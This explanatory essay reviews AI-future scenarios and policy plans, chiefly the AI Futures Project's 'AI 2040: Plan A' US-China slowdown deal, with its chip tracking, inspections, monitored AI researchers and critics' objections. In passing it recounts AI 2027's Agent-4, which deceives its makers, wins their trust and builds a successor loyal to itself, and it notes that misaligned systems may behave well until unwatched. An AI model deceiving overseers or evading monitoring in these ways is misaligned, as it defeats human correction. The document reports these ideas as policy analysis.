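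A milestone can also show whether the real world is moving towards a scenario. Suppose you give the Tool AI world a 10% chance, and you think a certain safety law has an 80% chance of passing by 2030 in that world and a 20% chance otherwise. If the law passes, the chance of the Tool AI world rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 3%. Neither result shows whether the law would make anyone safer.

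The $5,000 prize went to the eight people who left the best comments. Foresight could hardly have rewarded accuracy, because the competition ended in November 2025 and the questions stay open until 2030. Rewarding arguments also suited a set of stories intended to provoke criticism. Foresight's home page has no probabilities or resolved questions, so readers can't yet use it to judge either scenario by its forecasts.

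Even good figures would need careful interpretation. A review published by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, found that forecasters in the earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress narrowly beat chance. Despite the prize money, they did worse than on comparable questions across the site. Some questions were also poor measures of AI progress. One was about a ranking of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with AI. A question about d/acc could have the same flaw if it counted microgrids without considering how long they could run without the main grid.

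Metaculus and FLI had already used the name "AI Pathways" for an unrelated workshop in 2023. According to *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, professional forecasters and subject experts combined scenarios with probabilities to look for the policies that would most reduce the risk from misaligned AI. This is closer to what a government needs to know than a forecast that a law has a 30% chance of passing, which doesn't tell a minister whether to support it.

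### Working backwards from 2035

Foresight also teaches worldbuilding. Foresight Institute's *Worldbuilding for a Hopeful AI Future* introduces a free online course on AI and worldbuilding that it produced with FLI. The course covers technology, governance, economics and everyday life, and its guest lecturers include Ada Palmer, the historian who wrote *Terra Ignota*. Erkers, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as elte, wrote there that the course probably contained no new ideas for people who already worried about AI. She wanted it to bring in newcomers, especially those without technical jobs.

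Once somebody has imagined a good future, backcasting can supply its history. Take the dividend funds from the Tool AI scenario and put one in Orvane, the invented country with ten AI companies. Orvane has ten million adults, and its goal is to pay each of them $1,000 a year from 2035:

- **2035:** The dividend costs $10 billion a year. If the fund pays out 4% of its value annually, it must own $250 billion of assets.
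- **2028 to 2034:** If the government buys those assets in seven yearly instalments and they return 10% a year, each instalment is about $24 billion, or $2,400 per adult. Voters are unlikely to pay that for a later dividend of $1,000. Suppose, though, that the ten companies will be worth $1 trillion by 2035. A quarter of their shares would be enough, so the government decides to ask for shares.
- **2027:** The companies will give up shares only while they need something in return. They need grid connections for their data centres and expect to sign the contracts this year.
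- **Late 2026:** Officials must therefore start drafting a clause that exchanges connections for shares.

Working backwards from an appealing idea about 2035 has produced a task for this winter and shown that the obvious way to pay for the idea would probably fail, but it hasn't shown that the plan will work. If the government has to complete four steps, each with an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that the dividend is ever paid is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The companies might also move abroad, which is easy to miss when you start from a future in which they stayed.

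*Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence* (Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses backcasting on a larger scale, with 21 experts, to study European research and jobs up to 2045. It links global changes, such as how countries govern AI, to changes in the workplace, a connection that Orvane's chain leaves out.

### The RAND workshop

In June 2024, a year before AI Pathways appeared, the American research organisation RAND worked with the Long Run Institute to try backcasting on a world from an earlier Existential Hope competition. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the one-day event in Washington. The twelve participants included business leaders, financiers, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had a connection to the organisers.

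Half of them received *Rising Choir*, which resembles the two Pathways worlds combined. Regulation and technical limits have prevented AGI. An open-source program called V.O.I.C.E. gathers the opinions of billions of people so that they can govern themselves directly. Humanoid robots, about two per person, do over 95% of daily tasks. The other half received *The Singularis*, which RAND staff wrote as a less decentralised contrast. In it, people with AI enhancements live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week.

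Participants imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how AI had, to most people's surprise, made the world flourish. Each group had an hour to work out its story, and then a well-known journalist interviewed one of its members as if the book were real. Over lunch, participants heard about earlier technologies, including how long electricity took to raise productivity and how monopolies grew in the late nineteenth century. They spent the afternoon revising their stories.

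The *Rising Choir* group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario. Members doubted that a decentralised program would give enough weight to expert knowledge, or that countries with such different rules on data and speech would share a program. They also questioned, with good reason, the claim that the world economy would grow twentyfold by 2045. That would require growth of about 16% a year for twenty years, well above even China's average during its long boom.

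The other group produced the day's best piece of backcasting. In its scenario, patients with chronic diseases ask for AI implants as treatment, and regulators approve them one condition at a time. The devices gradually do more than repair the damage, until some people have abilities nobody was born with. No government has to decide in favour of enhanced humans. The story is believable because people have a reason to take each step, and it shows that a regulator might intervene at the point where treatment becomes enhancement.

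After lunch, both groups discussed institutions more broadly, including how communities have managed shared resources without a central state and why governments have so few AI experts of their own. By the end, participants wanted more flexible regulation, international cooperation and protection against monopolies, and some thought AI services might need to be regulated like water or electricity. These conclusions are reasonable, but a panel could have reached most of them without imagining life in 2045.

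Lempert and colleagues think the history lesson widened the discussion. It may have, but both groups heard it, so there was no comparison group. By the afternoon, both groups had also had a morning's practice and finished complaining about their scenarios, which could explain the change too. The organisers did not formally evaluate the workshop, and they recommend that future workshops give the history lesson to only some groups. They also recommend letting participants write their own scenarios, which might have kept the *Rising Choir* group from losing its morning to complaints.

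### The two worlds and the agents of 2026

Tool AI was easier to imagine as a starting point when agents were unreliable. As of late 2026, companies sell general-purpose agents that write and run software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Following the Tool AI path now means taking some permissions away from systems that businesses already use, and businesses will resist losing those permissions more than they would have resisted never having them. AI use is also spreading quickly. In *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution by 2035*, Barichella (2026) estimates that AI has over 1.5 billion monthly users and argues for limits that would keep humans in control up to 2035, the year in which Foresight's scenarios end.

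Aguirre still argues for tools. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, from May 2026, he called for legal liability, limits on what systems can access, guardrails outside the AI itself and international cooperation. Most of these can apply to agents that already exist. If a company must pay for the damage its agent causes, it has a reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow and to pay staff to check its actions. Liability works less well for a disaster so large that the company could never pay for it.

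The spread of agents strengthens the case for d/acc, since attackers can use them too. Defenders will also want their own. Foresight's d/acc world already relies on software that predicts demand for electricity and moves power between the grid, town batteries and vehicles, often too quickly for a person to approve each change. The software is autonomous and good at this task, but it can't do anything else. A rule against all autonomous AI would ban it, while a rule against combining autonomy with broad ability would allow it and still cover the general agents now on sale.

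## AI 2040: Plan A, a recommended history up to superintelligence

Neither of Foresight's worlds has a convincing way to stop a rival from building general agents. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, focuses on that problem. In the story, the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly, inspect each other's data centres and put off superintelligence until 2040.

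The scenario has six authors. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they include Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who also wrote *AI 2027*. In that forecast, the company OpenBrain automates its own research in 2027, and each generation of AI helps to build a better one. A system called Agent-4 doesn't share its makers' aims, but it wins their trust and designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, not to them. The authors expected such a race to end in human extinction or in a few people holding power irreversibly. The forecast also has a more hopeful ending, in which people change course at a crucial moment, but this was hardly a plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate last throw in American football.

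Plan A is meant to be a real plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that it addresses five problems. In order of concern, they are losing control of AI, a few people gaining too much power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons. He thinks delay would help with all of them.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the scenario assumes wisdom only on America's part, and that other governments try to thwart the plan when they have a reason to. Much of the plan's detail is therefore about how to catch a government that cheats as hard as it can.

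### From the crisis to the deal

If nobody intervened, AI companies in this world would fully automate their research in 2030, which is Larsen's median estimate. Kokotajlo expects this by the end of 2028, as he explained in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). In the story, the deal comes about a year before research would have been automated. On Kokotajlo's dates, it would have to come by the end of 2027, before the presidential election that leads to it.

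In "AI 2040: Plan A", Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, along with other modest reforms that don't stop the AI race. AI dominates the 2028 election, though Plan A doesn't say who wins. It suggests that AI companies might by then be spending more on data centres than America spends on its armed forces, so even a candidate with no interest in technology would need a position on AI.

Meanwhile America has several "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that had already prompted an unusually strong response from the White House. Officials see that events are getting out of control, but analysts warn that if America slows down alone, China will overtake it. In 2029 the president proposes that the two countries regulate AI together, and China agrees.

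China has several reasons to agree. Its leaders also worry about social disruption and can't rule out a catastrophe. Because China is behind, an enforced tie is better than losing, though this reason would weaken if China caught up before the talks began. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen in America before the deal. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

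Under the deal, each government regulates its own companies and can check what the others are doing, with no world regulator above them. Kokotajlo compares the arrangement to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two countries planned the war together while Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project. He expects hundreds of officials on both sides to be in constant contact, rather than meet once to sign an agreement.

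### Finding the chips

The two governments don't trust each other, so each has to gain from the deal even if the other is trying to cheat. The plan's solution is to track the specialised chips that companies need to train AI.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones, because only a few companies design them and only a few factories can make them, nearly all in America, China or places that depend on one of the two. The governments tell these companies to sell only to licensed customers, and send inspectors to check that they do. Most existing chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces. Officials trace the rest through sales records.

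"AI 2040: Plan A" estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments then move the chips to licensed data centres, where inspectors from the other country install monitoring equipment. Engineers would need another year or two to prepare this equipment. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

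It isn't quite clear what the missing 1.5% is a percentage of. Alexander applies it to each country's own chips. A reader commenting on *Additional Research for Plan A*, a list of open questions, quotes a different measure from Plan A's study of secret projects. The study estimates with 80% confidence that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI computing power. If China owned a fifth of the total, hiding 1.4% of the world's chips would mean hiding 7% of its own, whereas 1.5% of its own would be only 0.3% of the world's.

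Alexander reports that a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. A comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by a member of the team, helps to explain why. The project would have about thirty times less computing power than the leading laboratories had before the deal. The last year of work before one of those laboratories automated its research would take the secret project thirty years if progress were proportional to computing power, and about five and a half years (√30) if progress were proportional to the square root of computing power. The estimate of more than a decade lies between these, so it depends heavily on how much having fewer chips would slow AI research.

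The project would also have to stay secret the whole time. The same comment estimates around a 10% chance that an undetected project reaches the level of top human experts before 2040.

### A ceiling that both countries raise together

For about six months in 2029, large-scale AI research stops altogether. Plan A argues against a permanent halt, partly because the deal probably wouldn't last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A very long pause would also give the secret project the time it needs. As chips and algorithms improve, dangerous AI might eventually run on equipment that a university could own, which inspectors would never find.

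The countries therefore agree on a ceiling for how capable AI may be, and from the early 2030s they raise it together. The same companies as before train the AI, in inspected data centres, and people everywhere can use it. Other countries join in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

Companies can improve AI by using more chips or by finding better algorithms. The plan favours chips and tries to hold algorithms back, because a secret project could use algorithms that researchers leak or companies publish. The project gains nothing when the inspected companies double their chips, but an algorithm that is twice as efficient would let its own hidden chips do twice as much.

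In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. AI is now as good as the best human experts, but cheaper and faster, and the number of AIs doubles once or twice a year.

### What the slowdown does to the economy

Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In Plan A, GDP grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs.

Growth this fast could start another race. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year while China's grows at 100%. America's output is multiplied by 2.5 each year and China's by 2, so the ratio of America's output to China's grows by a factor of 1.25 every year. If the two economies start at the same size, America's is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as large as China's after ten years.

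The countries therefore limit growth to one doubling a year. If both grow at that rate, neither gains on the other. They keep to the limit by capping total computing power and letting countries trade permits for it. They also confine the fastest-growing industries to special zones that every party can monitor.

People who lose their jobs receive a "citizen's dividend". According to Alexander, it starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for sharply falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, while an economy that doubles annually grows only fourfold. The gap may be partly because the dividend is tied to computing power instead of GDP, and perhaps also because it takes a much larger share of the economy. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote in which the average person becomes about 200 times richer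 during the 2030s. That is easier to reconcile with annual doubling, since it takes fewer than eight doublings in ten years.

A wise president can't do all this without a willing Congress and public. *Plan A* explains their support by supposing that AI advisers become good enough at forecasting, and trustworthy enough, for voters and politicians to listen to them. This resembles *Computing Counsel* from FLI's contest and has the same weakness, since people who rely on the advice may gradually stop checking it.

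Kokotajlo expects material life to be "pretty great", with robots putting up new apartment buildings for anyone who wants to live in one. He is less sure about everything else. Political parties might break up and regroup around questions nobody argues about today, and ideas that AI systems discover might change people's religions. But humans would still think at human speed, so society would change more slowly than one would expect from the growth figures.

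### Alignment and the handover

The pause gives researchers time to solve alignment, with AI systems doing most of the work. Kokotajlo doesn't think a few months would be enough. A misaligned system that understands its situation may behave well until it no longer needs to, so developers can't wait for faults to appear and then fix them. They will probably also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and start again with a different design.

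He doubts that human researchers could do this alone in ten years. A billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might do it in a few years. They would put in 100 billion researcher-years every year, though many would duplicate each other's work or wait for experiments to finish. Because nobody can be sure at first that these researchers are trustworthy, the plan keeps them in guarded data centres where people and other AI systems check what they do.

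People also have to decide what the AI should be aligned with. It could obey governments, follow the general will of humanity or try to work out moral truths for itself. Alexander expects each country to choose its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AI systems would then settle their differences through bargaining that people couldn't follow.

Around 2040, once everyone is very confident that the AI systems are aligned, humans hand them what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and parliaments still make policy, but if a leader attempts a coup or orders a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses. This is much less than the Minds do in the Culture, but it is still an enormous power, because the AI could also refuse a sensible order and no human could then overrule it.

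In the story, the aligned systems start building superintelligence soon afterwards. Alexander says this is mainly for the sake of the narrative, and that if the systems asked to wait until 2100, people should let them. An epilogue discusses how humanity should divide up the galaxies. The authors kept it out of the main text because they worried that officials in Washington would find the auction rules strange.

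### The four principles

Kokotajlo summarized the plan to Rodriguez and Cox as four principles. The first is to **buy time**, so that AI improves every year at a pace people can follow, without an intelligence explosion.

The second is **total research transparency**. Companies would publish almost everything about how they train their models. Customers' conversations and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and let anyone who has them run it, would stay private. *Introducing Plan A* treats the deal mostly as a matter of chips, but the supplement *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* (2026) calls for far more openness than the two governments need to check each other. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on the newest models. Anyone could also pay for an AI to search a company's internal records and write a public report.

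The main reason for research transparency is that governments would otherwise regulate badly. An official who has to decide whether a new model is safe can now consult few people with the latest information outside the company that wants to sell it. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could check it for mistakes. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that rivals have the most expertise and the strongest incentive to notice when a company breaks the spirit of a vague rule.

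Openness also changes which inventions are profitable. Suppose a new training method costs $1 billion to develop and makes AI harder to monitor. If a company can keep it secret, it might win $3 billion of business from its competitors. If it has to publish the method at once, they all adopt it, and the inventor has spent $1 billion without gaining an advantage. "AI 2040: Plan A" argues that companies would then not develop such methods. But they would also have little reason to develop expensive methods that make AI safer, so regulators would have to require safety research or pay for it.

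Another reason for a public record of every stage of training is that whoever trains an AI could secretly make it loyal to a company's owner or to a president. The record would give outsiders a good chance of finding out.

One drawback of this openness is that secret projects can read the research too. Plan A very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to them under total transparency. Some progress would not leak because it consists of large datasets that never leave the data centres. About 47% would leak if researchers worked inside a secure site but went home afterwards, and 14% if they lived on site and sent nothing out. This last arrangement looks a lot like dath ilan's hidden project, and Plan A rejects it because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects. Plan A also acknowledges that a company might avoid testing its models for bad behaviour if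 it had to publish embarrassing results.

**Broad diffusion**, the third principle, means that many companies and countries should have AI about as good as the best. Kokotajlo thinks it would be far better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. At present they are starting with their own, which could leave a few executives in control of AI that nobody else has or understands. Slow progress and published research would mostly bring about diffusion, because they let others catch up. Customers who disliked how one company's AI behaved could then switch to another's, and citizens of a country that used AI for propaganda might be able to consult a foreign AI.

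The fourth principle, **reversibility**, deals with a problem the other three create. The plan lets the world keep building data centres throughout the pause. If the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with ten to a hundred times the computing power, and the intelligence explosion would be faster than the one the deal prevented. The countries therefore agree that if the deal fails, the data centres built under it will be destroyed. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". It should return everyone to roughly where they started, and it discourages both sides from breaking the deal, since they would lose the source of most of their new wealth.

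### Plans B, C, D and S

The president in the story has other options. Kokotajlo described them to Lawfare as a flowchart whose first question is whether America wants to race through an intelligence explosion faster than China.

Under Plan D, America races and doesn't slow down at all for safety. Kokotajlo says this was basically the companies' stated plan until recently. Under Plan C, America still has no deal with China but slows down at least a little for safety and governance. Researchers would have much less time for alignment than in Plan A. The letters seem to come from a 2025 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. His Plan B was a national effort to extend American companies' lead, which might give them one to three years for safety work.

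Plan S goes further than Plan A by banning large-scale AI research altogether. It is easier to enforce because inspectors only need to check that nobody is training new models and don't have to understand the research. When a reader argued for it, one of the authors replied on behalf of the AI Futures Project that it was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". They don't recommend it mainly because they expect a ban to be unstable. People would be giving up the benefits of better AI year after year, whereas Plan A pays them a dividend.

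Another reader wanted to use the extra decades to raise human intelligence, much as dath ilan does, and leave the problem to cleverer people. The author answered that cleverer people might just race faster. He also thought such a large increase in everyone's intelligence was very unlikely even within sixty years.

A version between A and S limits the supply of chips but lets algorithms improve. One supporter of the project thought this could gain 15 to 30 years. It would leave fewer data centres to fight over if the deal collapsed, but the secret project would benefit more from published research.

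### The authors' odds

Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. By early August, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate. He told Lawfare that he was encouraged by a petition from a thousand employees of AI companies, who wanted governments to be able to slow AI down and coordinate this internationally. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed the petition.

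Even if the countries make the deal, it may not last. The commenter who gave secret projects a 10% chance of success also gave the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening before 2040. That is a risk of about 6% a year over eleven years. At the same rate, the deal would have only a 25% chance of lasting 22 years, which helps explain the plan's urgency. The risk also limits the value of the plan's promise that the pause can continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved.

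If the deal has a 5% to 20% chance of happening and then a 50% chance of lasting, the chance that anything like the whole story comes true is between 2.5% and 10%.

Kokotajlo also puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the world follows Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, where the risk is one in six, or about 17%. His estimate is surprisingly low given a 50% chance that the deal fails. If the 15% covers both outcomes, at most 30% of failed deals could end in catastrophe (0.15/0.5), even if every catastrophe followed a failed deal. He would have to believe that a failed deal usually leaves the world safer than it was before, perhaps because of the alignment research done in the meantime and the destruction of the new data centres. If the 15% applies only when the deal lasts, the total risk is much higher. For example, if a failed deal carried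 a 60% risk, the overall risk under Plan A would be 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.6, or about 38%.

He recommends the plan anyway because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions. Suppose the total risk is his 15% under Plan A and 60% without it. If the plan has a 5% chance of happening, the overall risk is 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.6, or about 58%. Raising that chance to 20% lowers the overall risk to 51%, a very large gain for a policy proposal. But someone who puts the risk without the plan at 20% would get a gain of less than one percentage point, and would have much less reason to accept inspectors, growth limits and a treaty that has an even chance of failing.

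## Scenario scrutiny and the dispute over Plan A

Plan A's critics dispute its contents, and several also doubt that writing a story can test a policy. The AI Futures Project defended the method in 2025, before it had a plan to present. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a proposal for handling advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better.

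### Two questions and six faults

While writing, the author keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that serve it best, given its limits and what everyone else is doing. If a company in the story could earn a fortune by breaking a rule, the author has to let it do so or explain what stops it. The critic who suspected that Orvane's companies would search less hard for faults they had to publish was asking whether Orvane was in equilibrium.

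The simplest fault that writing a story can expose is that a proposal has no content. For example, a call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI can win wide approval, but anyone writing a story about it would have to decide which countries get a vote and what happens when the country that owns the chips is outvoted.

Other proposals rest on bad analogies. For example, a government might plan to retrain office workers, as it has retrained people before, because earlier waves of automation created new jobs. If AI could do all office work, the displaced workers would move into physical jobs while AI did research on robots, and the robots would then take those jobs too. A two-year training course would be of little use if the new job lasted only three years.

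Many people want America to beat China to AGI without having thought about what would follow. The team quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, who asks what America would do if it won and China then declared an emergency and caught up a year later. America could spend that year sabotaging or bombing Chinese laboratories, selling China a licence, or enjoying the economic growth. Anyone who can't choose among these options doesn't really know why winning would help.

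Hidden optimistic assumptions in a scenario often involve an actor ignoring their own interests. For example, a writer who has just invented a treaty may forget that its members were racing beforehand and are probably looking for a way out of it. Readers can find more of these assumptions by asking what would happen if alignment were much harder than the author expects, if the head of the leading company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if AI took so long to arrive that China learned to make all its own chips.

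The team's example of an inconsistency comes from its own drafts of AI 2040. It wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either country had an AI that could replace its best programmers. A robust agreement needs ways to check that the other side has paused, and much of that technology didn't exist. So the team added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, and changed what it recommends governments do now. This is good evidence that the method can improve a plan, although a careful reader of an ordinary policy paper might have noticed the gap too.

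Finally, a policy may miss the important part of the problem. The team's example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the damage they cause. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to make its research fifty times faster without knowing whether the system is aligned, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. If OpenBrain carries on, it may lose control of Agent-4, but if it stops, it gives up its lead. The threat of a lawsuit hardly affects this choice, because no courts would survive the worst outcome. The team accepts that liability could work against other dangers, such as criminals misusing AI, and that a modest policy needn't solve everything. But the policy's supporters should then write a scenario in which it matters, and notice how far that scenario departs from what they expect to happen.

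### The costs the team concedes

Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The team compares the test to asking a builder for blueprints and a budget, which rules out some hopeless bids but doesn't show the client which of the others to accept. The team also concedes four drawbacks.

Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which ones matter or how confident the author is in each. An author can't gracefully write, for example, that America nationalises AGI "with 38% probability". Stories also take longer to read than a list of principles, so a busy official needs the list as well. And authors may become more confident just because they have been specific, while still being confused about the parts they skipped. The team hopes outside reviewers will find those parts.

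The team thinks the biggest risk may be relying too much on one future. People judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them, and a scenario's author has imagined one future in great detail. Suppose that future has a 10% chance of happening, and a policy lowers the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 10% in it but raises the risk from 50% to 55% in all the others. The policy would look excellent in the scenario, but the overall risk would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 55%, or 50.5%, slightly higher than the 50% risk without the policy. The team suggests writing several scenarios with different starting points, though each takes many months.

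One reader thought the question about equilibrium does not work when leaders act on ego or whim. If Xi Jinping insulted Donald Trump on television, neither country's interests would change, but American policy might. The team had partly anticipated this objection in a footnote, allowing actors to depart from their interests as long as the author explains why.

The method also depends on authors accepting unwelcome results. Kokotajlo told Lawfare about a Japanese war game before the Battle of Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans hid his fleet to the north and wrecked the Japanese one. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know and were waiting.

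### What the authors want and what they think they can get

Richard Ngo was a paid part-time consultant on the project, mostly criticising drafts, and wrote up his remaining objections at the team's request. He calls Plan A an optimistic forecast. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* explains that this format makes it hard to tell the authors' aims from details they included for realism. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and the handover comes in 2040. Ngo wants a far slower handover, because most people could hardly understand such a change in two years, let alone consent to it. It is unclear whether the authors agree with him but think nothing slower is feasible, or are happy with the pace.

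He thinks this ambiguity is politically harmful. If a group known for worrying about AI recommends five centuries of progress in five years, anyone who wants slower progress will look unreasonable, even though hardly anyone else has asked to go that fast. He advised the team to remove every date after the deal, since the pace should depend on how alignment research goes and what citizens vote for.

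Mowshowitz replies that a story like this needs dates, that critics would have mocked the authors for leaving them out, and that the authors would also prefer a slower handover. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, pointed Ngo to a supplement that separates the aspirations from the predictions. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team wishes it had done better at separating the two, but calls scenarios the worst way to recommend AI policy "except for all the other ways". The supplement should satisfy a diligent reader, but it doesn't help people who hear only the title. The team could have helped them by leaving the year out of the title.

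The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn had the same difficulty with the Consortium, the group of governments that steers AI in the story and makes one wise decision after another. 1a3orn couldn't tell whether the authors predict these decisions or only hope for them, and thought the difference mattered because the authors say little about how the governments would reach them. To support a prediction, the authors would need to argue that powerful governments bargaining in their own interests would choose well. If they are only expressing a hope, the story shows what good decisions could achieve, but not that the deal would produce them.

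Ngo also worries that writers who treat a race between America and China as the natural state of affairs may persuade governments to start one. He expects AI to frighten both governments for domestic reasons long before it reaches superintelligence. America's parties would each fear the other's use of it, and China's leaders care a great deal about stability, so both countries might choose to go slowly. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Larsen answers that people in Washington already think and talk in terms of a race, and that a plan has to acknowledge this. In August, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right, but that people who do believe in the race should still follow the plan.

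Kokotajlo's argument works for readers who already believe in the race, but it doesn't address the effect on everyone else. That effect seems hard to measure, though, and one scenario is unlikely to matter much compared with what companies and governments say.

### Krier's case against big plans

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made nine objections, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes at length. He dislikes scenarios because they fix their assumptions early, and critics then have to argue within them. He also thinks that they blur description, prediction and advice, that their detail makes the mixture look more coherent than it is, and that it is easy to design one that favours the outcome you want.

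The team says writing the scenario was actually very difficult. They often wrote up an idea they liked, then found it contradicted another part of the plan and had to choose between the two. Both sides could be right. Requiring consistency rules out many stories, but plenty remain, and the author still chooses which one to publish.

Krier also distrusts any big plan made in advance. Plan A reminds him of central planning, whereas governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open. He would rather let societies proceed by trial and error, with precautions against a few dangers such as engineered diseases. The team replies that its plan allows much more trial and error, because researchers would get about ten years to test alignment methods and regulations instead of a few months. It compares Plan A to the plan for the Normandy landings, whose planners knew that events would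 depart from it.

A commenter pointed out that compulsory openness might give officials more room to experiment and still be a very large change at the start. This seems right, because researchers could try many things under Plan A, but governments would have to set up the inspections and chip controls almost at once, with far less chance to test them first.

His more serious objection is about state power. He notes that the horrors of the past usually came from governments, and Plan A gives governments network taps and the ability to shut down most of the computing used for training. The team answers that an American president can already commandeer an AI company or block its exports, and that the taps would let the public and other countries see what the US government can see now. Another commenter replied that using those powers today takes a lot of political capital, and that the courts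 might stop the president. Plan A would probably make some abuses easier both to commit and to notice.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. 1a3orn adds that almost everything people do in this world passes through an AI, and that the plan includes elaborate penalties for leaving the deal but none for spying on citizens. Kokotajlo told 1a3orn that the plan would still work fairly well with much more private use of AI and without its ban on releasing model weights. The team could usefully add that concession to the plan.

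One reader found the team's reply to Krier too angry. Another counted 16 of Krier's statements in its list of "false representations" and thought some were ordinary disagreements. For example, Krier calls the plan de facto nationalisation, and the team says this is wrong because the companies stay private. But a critic can reasonably call it that when companies must publish their research and obey a government limit on how good their products may be.

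Much of this quarrel comes from different expectations about AI. Krier doubts that the economy will grow by 50% in 2032, and a member of the team suspects that he doesn't believe in superintelligence in their sense. Vitalik Buterin, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, similarly thinks that Plan A's critics make sense if AI is a normal technology, but not if superintelligence is possible by 2030. He doesn't know which is true. He suggests that the two sides agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and take a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them happen. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect enough of the events to happen, and worriers because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would honour the agreement, since people have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

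### Would either country sign?

Friedman criticizes the method in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He says a story can't test a policy if its writers just assume the political change the policy needs.

Stated this broadly, the objection would rule out too much. An economist can study a carbon tax without proving that Congress will pass it, and Kokotajlo thinks a good policy is worth recommending even to an audience that probably won't listen. But the economist can't assume that everyone will pay the tax, and Friedman's better examples concern assumptions of this kind. American companies own the laboratories, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' complaints, and the Senate has to consent to a formal treaty. China is good at building things quickly and bad at honest disclosure. Friedman thinks Plan A gives each country the other's strengths,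 so America can command its industry and China can open its records. If so, Plan A stipulates much more than a wise president.

He also thinks they underestimate how hard the bargaining would be. Plan A attracts China by giving it algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington would least like to make. But a deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspections wouldn't resolve this conflict, because they only check whether a country is keeping a deal it has already accepted.

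A simple model shows when a shared danger can overcome this. Suppose each country cares only about its share of future influence, out of 100. If they race, America expects to end up with 70 and China expects 50. These add up to 120, so no deal can give both what they expect. Now suppose both think the race has a probability *p* of ending in a catastrophe that leaves them with nothing, and that a deal would remove this risk. Their expectations from racing fall to 70(1 − *p*) and 50(1 − *p*). A deal can then satisfy both if 120(1 − *p*) is less than 100, which requires *p* to be above about 17%. If the deal still carried the 15% risk that Kokotajlo attributes to Plan A, *p* would have to be above 29%. Enough fear can therefore make a deal possible, though Friedman is right that it doesn't determine who gets what.

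But China's leaders would have to feel that fear. Friedman suggests that they could fully understand the danger and still prefer a weaker AI of their own to a stronger one they share. 1a3orn notes that China is perhaps eight months behind in AI but leads in electricity, batteries and robots, so it may not see itself as losing. Kokotajlo agrees that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but says America would then have more reason to want a deal.

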